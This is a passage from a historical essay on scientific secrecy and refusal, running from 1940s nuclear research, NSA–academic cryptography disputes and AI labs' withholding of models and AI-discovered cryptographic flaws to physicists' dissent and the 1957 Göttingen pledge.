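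Roosevelt's new defence research committee took over the uranium work in the summer of 1940, and the army took it over in 1942. After that, physicists could no longer decide when to resume publishing. The Berkeley chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their report on the discovery of plutonium in January 1941, but it was not published until 1946. That year's Atomic Energy Act made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, with penalties up to death. Physicists had kept their promise under Breit's scheme almost perfectly, but the scheme did not stop the bomb and was not designed to.

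### The withheld graphite measurement

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram then asked him too, and Fermi agreed.

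In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured a much higher neutron absorption in graphite than Fermi had, and the Germans gave up on graphite. They spent the war trying to get enough heavy water. *Piles of piles* (2020) attributes the German decision to Bothe's error, and Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. Physicists express neutron absorption as an area, here in millibarns. Fermi got 3.0 for pure carbon, and Bothe got 7.5, give or take 1. A German calculation at the time put the limit for a working reactor at 7.8. The modern figure for carbon is about 3.2, but Park and colleagues think Fermi came close to it by mistake, since his graphite was impure and a repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Bothe's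 graphite was the purest that Germany made in quantity, but it contained far more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than the American kinds. After correcting for the errors of the time, Park and colleagues put Bothe's graphite at 7.7 and the best American graphite at 4.1.

The Germans discovered part of this themselves. Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron in April 1941, and army reviewers acknowledged in February 1942 that Bothe's sample had been impure. They still rejected graphite because they thought making it purer was practically impossible. American manufacturers solved the problem by using an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and their work had the highest priority rating in the war economy. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi's measurement.

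If Fermi had published, the Germans would have had reason to doubt Bothe's figure at once and to look for boron a few months sooner. They might have believed Fermi's figure, because Werner Heisenberg had already predicted a value of 3. But they would still have lacked the coke, so the silence probably made little difference to the German reactor. Szilard could not have known that in 1940, and he gave up almost nothing by keeping quiet.

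Turner's prediction was arguably the more valuable secret, because it pointed to a bomb that needed no separation of uranium isotopes. The secret lasted about two months, until July 1940, when Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported to the German army that a reactor could turn uranium into a new element usable as an explosive.

### Flerov and the missing papers

Withholding research from publication can also reveal that a secret project exists. In early 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, Flerov concluded that the Americans had a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet one. He warned that once the West had a bomb, there would be “no time to decide who was guilty” of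 neglecting the work.

Flerov's letter is a weak explanation for the Kremlin's interest in the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, attributes the Kremlin's interest to spies, who reported the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. An archival note on a letter from Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, credits both the scientists and the spies. Stalin would probably have learned of the American project even if US journals had kept publishing nuclear physics.

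Flerov's inference was nevertheless correct, and Szilard had also treated another country's silence as evidence of a race. In April 1940, Szilard drafted a letter to Joliot-Curie mentioning reports that Germany was preventing publications on uranium and working on it in secret. He took these reports as a reason to reconsider publishing.

### Cryptographers and the NSA

For most of the twentieth century, governments did nearly all serious work on codes. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which reads foreign communications and protects American ones, now had academic competitors.

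In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference with papers on cryptography. He warned that presenting such work to foreigners might break arms export rules. He wrote as a member of the institute without mentioning the NSA, which said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers thought Hellman could safely speak but worried about his students, so he presented their papers himself at the conference that October while they stood beside him. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop researchers publishing would be unconstitutional.

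The government had firmer legal power over patents. In April 1978 it imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent an encryption device, and on Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor with a voice scrambler. Anyone who disclosed an invention covered by such an order risked two years in prison. Davida's university protested, the press publicized both cases, and the government withdrew both orders within the year.

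The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In early 1979 he gave a public speech, which was unusual for the head of such a secretive agency, and argued that unrestricted publication could damage the country's ability to read foreign signals and protect its own. In response, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group, with members from scientific societies, universities and the NSA. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and would have to explain them as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to an advisory committee, but would remain free to publish regardless of the committee's decision.

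Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent. He argued that banks and other businesses needed good codes, and that codes become trustworthy only when outsiders publish attacks on them. He also objected that cryptography has no clear boundary with the rest of mathematics and computer science, so a review would spread into both. He added that a voluntary system could become compulsory.

Some researchers submitted papers for review and were apparently asked for few changes, while others ignored the scheme without penalty. Meanwhile, cryptography research spread abroad, where American reviewers had no authority, and companies began to sell encryption products. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman, and Xerox agreed. A reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.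 By then the review served little purpose. In the 1990s the government turned from trying to limit what researchers published to demanding backdoors in commercial products.

The NSA could not get hundreds of academics to submit papers, but a smaller agreement with one team at IBM did hold. In 1974 the IBM engineers designing what became the federal encryption standard discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers. They strengthened their design against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method to themselves. It stayed secret for about sixteen years, until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that the team had known about the method and kept it secret.

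The IBM engineers resembled Breit's physicists more closely than the academic cryptographers did. They were few, they could say exactly what they were hiding, and the government wanted them to hide it. The Study Group had only the government's backing, and many researchers suspected that the NSA wanted weak public codes for its own convenience. Even a secret with government backing may not last. British government mathematicians had worked out public-key encryption by 1973 and stayed silent until 1997, by which time people all over the world were using the version that academics had found independently.

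### From GPT-2 to the December 2026 statement

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and declined to release the full version because people might use it for spam, fake news or impersonation. It did publish a paper describing the method, and it released a small version of the model first and larger ones in May and August. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to train. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

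OpenAI had presented the delay partly as practice for more dangerous models, and by that standard it was reasonable. It kept GPT-2 from the public for nine months, but there is little sign that this made anyone safer. The withheld work was barely secret, the danger was speculative, and no government was asking OpenAI to withhold it.

Leading laboratories have since become much less open. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and computing power out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, and a company has a strong incentive to cite safety. Szilard faced the same ambiguity in 1939, when he saw a telegram calling Joliot-Curie's experiments secret and assumed that Joliot-Curie was just protecting his priority, as scientists ordinarily did. Other developers have stayed more open. DeepSeek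 let anyone download R1 and published a paper on how it had trained the model, so one company's silence about its methods does not prevent such methods from becoming public.

Restrictions now often concern what a model can do. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a “critical” level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the strongest of those abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

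The decision about cryptography that December looks more like the one made in 1940. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The statement does not name any affected algorithm.

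Anthropic does not keep all such work secret. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December case differed because people depend on the vulnerable cryptography and have something to replace it with. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the new federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and they have moved their own switch to those standards up to the first half of 2027. Fission had no such remedy, but here even a year or two of delay would help, because systems that have switched by then will be safe from these attacks.

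The companies also defended the research by pointing out that there are laboratories outside the United States, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument is consistent with withholding the methods, but it suggests they will not stay secret for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and it now knows that there is something to find, which Flerov had to infer from missing papers.

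The government's part in the decision is harder to assess. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the administration and the companies coordinated their statements to calm fears about encryption. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objected that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. One of the agencies involved is the NSA, which could use the weaknesses to read other people's messages, so Davida's old suspicion applies. On 2 December, however, the NSA publicly urged a rapid move to the new standards, which would stop it from using these weaknesses against any system that moves. Breit told his authors that he expected their papers to be published eventually, but the joint statement does not say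 whether or when the companies will publish the methods.

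## Refusal and dissent inside nuclear weapons programmes

Scientists who kept results from an enemy still had to live with how their own government used those results. Between 1943 and 1954, some physicists who objected refused to join a weapons programme, some left, and others stayed and argued from inside. Because the programmes were secret, few objectors stated a red line publicly, and hardly anyone outside heard the others' objections.

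### The replacement objection

The usual argument against refusing is that someone else will do the work. It resembles the argument that a rival will build the weapon anyway, except that a colleague takes the rival's place. If a laboratory can replace the refuser with an equally good physicist, refusing changes who builds the weapon but doesn't delay it. Refusing may even do harm, because it leaves decisions to people with fewer scruples.

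Defenders of refusal reply that it can inform outsiders, delay a project that depends on scarce skills, or set an example. But it informs outsiders only if the refuser has an audience, causes delay only if the project can't replace the refuser's skills, and sets an example only if colleagues hear of it and are free to follow it.

The objection also undermines the claim that physicists have a duty to join, because if a substitute would do the same work, joining makes no more difference than refusing. Nor does it apply to people who refuse because they think the work is wrong. They don't have to show that refusing will stop the work, just as a person who refuses to take part in a killing doesn't have to show that the victim will survive.

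### Refusing to join: Meitner and Wiener

Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out in the winter of 1938–39 that uranium nuclei were splitting, and named the process fission. When she was invited to join the British scientists going to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, she answered, “I will have nothing to do with a bomb!” Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* dates the invitation to 1943, and the National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* to 1942. The later date fits better, because the British team only began moving there at the end of 1943. Undark traces her refusal to the First World War, when she nursed soldiers near the Russian front.

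Frisch accepted the invitation, and the project did not obviously need his aunt, Lise Meitner. Nobody outside the project heard of her refusal at the time, so it could set an example only for people who read about it years later. After Hiroshima, a Stockholm newspaper speculated that she had taken the secret to the Allies, and Time called her a "pioneer contributor to the atomic bomb".

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had worked on the automatic aiming of anti-aircraft guns during the war, later publicly refused to give a missile researcher a copy of a wartime paper. In his reply, which the Atlantic Monthly printed in January 1947, Wiener (1947) wrote that scholars had customarily given information to anyone who seriously sought it, but that he would not do so for guided missiles. He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown him that supplying scientific information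 was not necessarily innocent (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017). He also said he would not publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

Wiener had drawn a red line, but he conceded in advance that others could supply what he withheld, telling the researcher that he was free to ask the government organisation that owned the paper. In *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist newspaper Labor Action, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of “limited utility”, and thought that Wiener's critics had lower moral standards but better logic. Fenwick was right about missiles, since the United States built them without Wiener's help. But Wiener gave his reasons to a national audience, and a magazine for engineers was still quoting them seventy years later.

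### Leaving: Rotblat and Kapitsa

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944. He wanted an Allied bomb to deter Hitler from using a German one. Some forty years later, he wrote that General Groves had remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Groves's 1954 testimony gives this recollection some support, since he said he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge of the project.

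Late in 1944, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave. He describes what followed in *Rotblat Account*. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily showed that the agents had invented conversations, but he had also broken a security rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, which made him vulnerable. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve, officially because he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

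By Rotblat's account, most of his colleagues had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Those who did have qualms most often said they stayed out of curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat gathered these reasons partly from conversations long after the war, so hindsight may have affected them. None of the reasons he lists is that a substitute would have done the work anyway. The replacement objection therefore seems to have mattered less to scientists deciding whether to leave than it does in later debates.

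In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. Rotblat was forbidden to give his reasons, so he could not inform or persuade anyone, and the work didn't slow down. His influence came later, through the Pugwash Conferences, meetings of scientists on nuclear dangers. He helped found the conferences and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. He was less sure of himself than his admirers were, and wrote that because he was not an absolute pacifist, he could not guarantee that he would behave differently if it happened again.

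The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa withdrew from the Soviet bomb project for reasons other than a moral objection to the weapon. After Hiroshima, Stalin put him on the committee that was to build the bomb, under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. Kapitsa's assistant says in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Pavel Rubinin* (1992) that Kapitsa could not work with Beria because of how the state treated scientists. Kapitsa told Stalin so in a letter, and compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. According to The New York Review of Books, he also thought that the administrators had given his institute the wrong part of the work, and he accepted that his country would need the bomb if others had it. In Khrushchev's memoirs, excerpted in Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals*, Kapitsa says that scientists are like artists and want people to talk about their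 work.

Stalin let Kapitsa leave the committee and then dismissed him from the institute he had founded, which another physicist took over. Kapitsa worked in a makeshift laboratory at his country house until 1955, effectively under house arrest for much of that time. After a meeting with Stalin in January 1946, Kurchatov noted a question about which other scholars to bring into the project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so any delay Kapitsa caused was small.

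His case shows that a dictatorship could punish a scientist for withdrawing even when the quarrel was about management. It also had little influence as an example. People in the West heard that he had refused to work on the bomb, but also heard rumours, listed in The New York Review of Books, that he was the Soviet "atom tsar".

### The objections of 1945

Most of the scientists who questioned the bomb in 1945 stayed in their jobs. They were concentrated at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where much of the laboratory's share of the work was done and scientists had time to think about what came next. On 11 June a committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck and including Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, finished a report for the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson.

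*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued mainly from American interests. Other countries knew the basic physics, so secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. A larger stockpile would not protect it either, because nuclear weapons favour whoever strikes first. Only an international agreement could protect it, and the United States would struggle to win the trust this required if it suddenly used a secretly developed weapon on Japan. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then use it on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

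The committee also argued that, if agreement was unlikely, America should delay even a demonstration to lengthen its lead, because an arms race would begin as soon as the world learned that the bomb worked. Here, as with the secrecy of 1940, rivalry was a reason for restraint. The committee's guess that other countries would need three or four years to catch up was accurate for the Soviet Union. The committee also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. That judgement was weaker, since Japan surrendered within days of the second bomb, though historians still dispute how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed.

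According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide wrongly told him that Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a note that raised doubts about its recommendations and urged Stimson to study it.

The Interim Committee, Stimson's advisory group on the bomb, already had a panel of four scientists to consult: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Four days later, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) answered that they could “propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war” and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They did advise telling Russia, France and China about the weapon first. Although they had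 just given advice on a political and military problem, they added that scientists had no claim to special competence in such matters. On 21 June the committee confirmed that the United States should use the bomb at the earliest opportunity against an urban and industrial target.

In July Compton had Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, ask the staff what they thought. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

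| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the way most likely to bring a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
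| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides cited this result as support. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added the first two rows and said that 61% favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. In 1960, U.S. News and World Report added the second and third rows and said that 72% favoured a demonstration and a new chance to surrender. Both could count the second option because a “military demonstration in Japan” could mean anything from bombing an isolated base to destroying a small city. Only 13% chose an option that clearly ruled out military use in the war.

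Szilard meanwhile circulated a petition to President Truman. His first version, in early July, opposed using the bomb on moral grounds. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), he reminded colleagues that people condemned Germans for staying silent about Nazi crimes. He then softened the text to win more signatures. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July and has 70 signatures, including his. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities.

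The revised text would not clearly have ruled out Hiroshima. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which promised the Japanese a chance to lead peaceful lives, and Japan's government publicly dismissed them. An official could have made a reasonable case that America had met Szilard's condition, although the declaration left out the fate of the emperor and so was arguably not detailed enough.

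Army officers stopped Szilard's July 1945 petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, because it hinted that a bomb was nearly ready. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures, telling him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Howard Gest, a chemist who signed at Oak Ridge, later used archives to trace the petition's route. According to his *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, colleagues persuaded Szilard to use official channels, so he gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton sent it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July, and Groves delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August. Stimson's assistant put it in the secret file, and Truman never saw it. Gest counted about 152 signatures on its various versions.

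An army captain, Gordon Arneson, explained the decision not to pass on what the dissenters had written in a memorandum the next year. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to express their views through the panel of four. The main weakness of objecting from inside is that officials can use the consultation as a reason to disregard other dissent, as they did here after the panel told them that opinion was divided.

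The signers faced some repercussions. On 4 July Groves was already asking Churchill's science adviser about Szilard's past conversations, looking for evidence against him (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, 1945). Lists filed with the petition classify the signers as “Important” or “Not Important” and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the documents, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) says that few signers kept working in the weapons industry, because some could not get clearance and others still objected to the work.

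### The 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 raised the question again, this time about a weapon no one had yet built. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the “Super”, uses an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding it, so the size of the explosion has no natural limit. Teller, Lawrence and several politicians wanted to build one as fast as possible. They argued that the Soviets would eventually succeed and that forgoing the weapon would mean accepting second place, or even surrendering.

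The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American programme, put the question to its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October; the ninth, Seaborg, was in Europe. No one present supported a high-priority effort.

The members supported other work on nuclear weapons. The General Advisory Committee's report (1949) recommended producing more uranium and plutonium, making more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and working on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient. The report also did not exaggerate the technical difficulties of the Super, and gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. But the committee warned that the only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode it, so the step from research to building a weapon was a natural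 place to stop.

The members disagreed about how to make the commitment. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex stating that a super bomb “might become a weapon of genocide” and “should never be produced”. They recommended that America renounce the weapon whatever anyone else did. Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger language in their minority annex, calling the weapon “necessarily an evil thing considered in any light”, but they tied the American renunciation to an invitation to other nations to join a pledge. The rest of the members' report says this minority wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet reply.

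Both annexes explained why restraint would be safe even if the Soviets built the weapon first. The majority thought it far from certain that the Soviets would produce it within a decade, and argued that an American programme would not deter them from trying. The majority also argued that if the Soviets did build and use it, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with the new weapon. Fermi and Rabi added that other countries could probably detect a test, so a pledge could work without inspectors.

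The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb of this kind six years later, so the majority's forecast of Soviet progress was wrong. The majority's point about retaliation did not depend on that forecast.

The report recommended that the government declassify enough information to state its policy publicly. If Truman had agreed, the United States would have had an official red line. Instead, the report stayed secret until 1974.

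### Truman's decision and the physicists' return

On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior officials for about seven minutes to discuss the hydrogen bomb. By one participant's account, he asked whether the Russians could build one, and when the officials said yes, he replied that in that case there was no choice. He then announced that work on the bomb would continue. The committee had argued that America would be safe even if the Russians succeeded, an argument that Truman's reported question did not address.

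Four days later, twelve physicists published a statement saying that no nation had the right to use such a bomb, however righteous its cause. They included Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. The statement asked the United States to declare that it would never use the bomb first, but the government made no such declaration. The twelve did not promise to refuse to work on the bomb themselves.

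Secrecy constrained even critics who had left the laboratories. That spring Bethe wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for Scientific American, and the commission had 3,000 copies of the magazine burned because it thought the article revealed too much.

Bethe had turned down Teller's invitation to work on the hydrogen bomb in October 1949. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, changed his mind, and he went back to Los Alamos. He said later that the Cold War seemed about to turn hot, that somebody else would do the work if he didn't (the replacement objection), and that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. People usually turn to the replacement objection as Bethe did, to explain taking part once they have begun to doubt that the work is wrong. It seldom convinces those who are sure.

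Fermi also returned. He told the 1954 Oppenheimer hearing that he had wanted to “outlaw the thing before it was born” (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). In the summer of 1950 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated how fusion would spread through the deuterium and found that in the existing design it would probably die out. Bethe too hoped at first to show that the weapon was impossible.

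In early 1951 Teller and Ulam found a way for a small atomic explosion to ignite an arbitrarily large mass of fusion fuel. Most of the remaining resistance among the advisers collapsed. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that the 1949 programme had been a tortured thing, while the new one was “technically so sweet that you could not argue about that”. Bethe spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos helping to complete the design. On 1 November that year the United States exploded a device called Mike, with a force equal to ten million tons of TNT.

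The Teller–Ulam idea made the weapon more feasible but no less genocidal, so it should not have mattered if the annexes had rested only on morality. Many of the physicists had evidently relied on their technical doubts more than the language of the annexes suggests, or else they thought that a weapon this feasible was now within Soviet reach too. Bethe was uneasy about his own part, and told the 1954 hearing that he still felt he might have done the wrong thing.

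### Whether waiting would have been dangerous

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint, so in August 1953 they would still have tested a bomb of a few hundred kilotons that drew part of its energy from fusion. America would already have had King, a 500-kiloton bomb powered by fission alone, which Bethe had proposed as a substitute for the Super. The Soviet test would then have prompted an American crash programme with better computers and more data than in 1950.

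In the worst case York thought plausible, the Soviets would have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as they actually did, and America would have tested one between September 1955 and April 1956, a few months before or after them. The gap would have mattered little, because building up a stockpile takes years and America had more factories. York thought it more probable that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or 1958, because they would not have learned from the Mike test that a better design existed, or had its fallout to analyse.

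York, who dated the high-priority efforts of both countries to the winter of 1949–50, wrote before Soviet scientists could describe their side. Andrei Sakharov and others were working on fusion weapons in 1948, the year he proposed the layered design that the Soviets tested in 1953. The Soviet government did order full development in February 1950, within a month of Truman's announcement, so the American decision may have hurried an existing programme. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and Beria from going ahead, and that they would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness. Soviet accounts also say that the scientists learned nothing useful from Mike's fallout.

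This evidence makes mutual restraint look less likely, but York had already given it much less than an even chance. It also weakens his guess that the Soviets would have taken longer. His worst case still holds, because it assumes the Soviets worked as fast as they really did. York's argument is weaker on politics, because it requires an American government to hold back from January 1950 until August 1953, through the Korean War, which changed Bethe's mind within months. Waiting would probably have done the United States little military harm, but it is doubtful that any president could have kept waiting that long.

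### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had been one of the main advocates of the hydrogen bomb. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition, sent the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and continued to oppose it after Truman decided to develop it.

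At the hearing in April 1954, Oppenheimer said that the committee's opposition was not unqualified or permanent. The commission's lawyer then read him the majority annex and asked whether it said that a super bomb “should never be produced”. Oppenheimer agreed that it did, as Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported. The government had asked him for this advice in confidence and now used his exact words to test his loyalty. Rabi, who thought the proceeding absurd, told the board that Oppenheimer was a consultant, “and if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him”.

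The security board reviewing Oppenheimer's clearance found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring it, and called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four to one. Its stated reasons were defects of character and his associations, not his dissent.

Rabi had signed the more harshly worded annex, yet he kept his clearance and succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee. Dissent alone evidently did not end a career, but it became dangerous for someone with another weakness on file, such as Oppenheimer's Communist connections or Rotblat's visits to Santa Fe. Colleagues with anything compromising in their own past could conclude that dissent was risky for them too. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary annulled the 1954 decision against him.

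## Joint public pledges not to take part in weapons work

Most of the physicists who objected inside the weapons programmes did so alone or in secret, so officials could replace them or file their objections away. In a joint pledge, scientists publicly promise, by name, not to do a specified kind of work. Eighteen West German physicists made such a pledge about nuclear weapons in 1957, and other researchers and companies have since made pledges about missile defence, germ warfare and armed robots.

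### How a joint pledge works

People who sign a pledge promise something within their own power, so they can keep it whether or not the government listens. Petitioners need someone else to act, and that person may never see the petition, as happened with Szilard's in 1945. A pledge also requires a greater sacrifice, because signatories may have to turn down a grant or leave a post, while petitioners can go on doing the same job.

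A joint pledge partly answers the objection that anyone who refuses will be replaced, because some of the likely replacements have refused too. The number of signatures needed depends on who is left to do the work. Eighteen may be enough in a country with only a few dozen physicists able to lead a bomb project, but several thousand may be too few if the government needs only a hundred willing research teams.

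Well-known signers attract press coverage and are harder to punish. They also look worse if they are caught breaking their word, but the chance of that depends on how easily outsiders can check. Academics normally name their funders in their papers, so colleagues would probably notice a professor who took money from a fund he had promised to boycott. An engineer who broke a pledge by working on a secret weapon would be much less likely to be caught.

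### The Göttingen Eighteen

In October 1954, as part of the agreements that let West Germany rearm and join NATO, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on West German territory. German History in Documents and Images' *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954) includes his declaration, in which he also accepted outside supervision.

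Franz Josef Strauß, who became defence minister in 1956, wanted West Germany's new army to have tactical nuclear weapons, for use on the battlefield. Over wine after meetings of an official advisory group, he revealed to the country's leading nuclear physicists that he wanted bombs under national control. The physicists feared that the government would one day ask them to build these bombs and call them traitors if they refused, so they decided to announce their refusal in advance.

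In November 1956 the physicists wrote privately to Strauß and the minister for atomic affairs that none of them would work on nuclear weapons, and that they would go public if the government planned to acquire any. At a meeting in January Strauß abused them and threatened them with the law on treason. He then told them that the government did not want a national nuclear force either, but that Western Europe would need its own once the Americans left. Several of the physicists thought they had now done enough, but they changed their minds on 5 April 1957, when Adenauer told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a further development of artillery.

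Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker drafted a reply, and on 12 April Otto Hahn had it telephoned to the press. The University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto* gives the text and the names of all eighteen signatories. Six of them, including Weizsäcker, Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, had been prisoners at Farm Hall.

In the *Göttingen Declaration*, the physicists Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957) corrected Adenauer, pointing out that a single tactical bomb could do about as much damage as the one dropped on Hiroshima. They conceded that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, and said they were not competent to advise the great powers. But they argued that a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by voluntarily giving up nuclear weapons of every kind. In any case, they wrote, none of them would “take part in the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons”.

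In Britain, The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) treated the pledge as a hint that the signers would not help make a German bomb. The pledge was firmer than that, but the signers had to explain that nobody had yet asked them to make one.

Adenauer answered the same day that the advice to renounce nuclear weapons had nothing to do with science. Strauß added that the physicists were not responsible for protecting Europe from a Soviet attack. This appeal to a rival's threat had less force here than in most cases in this history, because American weapons already deterred the Soviet Union and the signers were not asking America to give them up.

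With an election due in September, Adenauer wanted to end the dispute. On 17 April he met five of the physicists, and they agreed on a joint statement. In it, the government repeated Adenauer's 1954 promise not to produce nuclear weapons and said it therefore had no reason to approach the scientists about developing them. Adenauer conceded nothing more, and his party won the election with just over half the vote.

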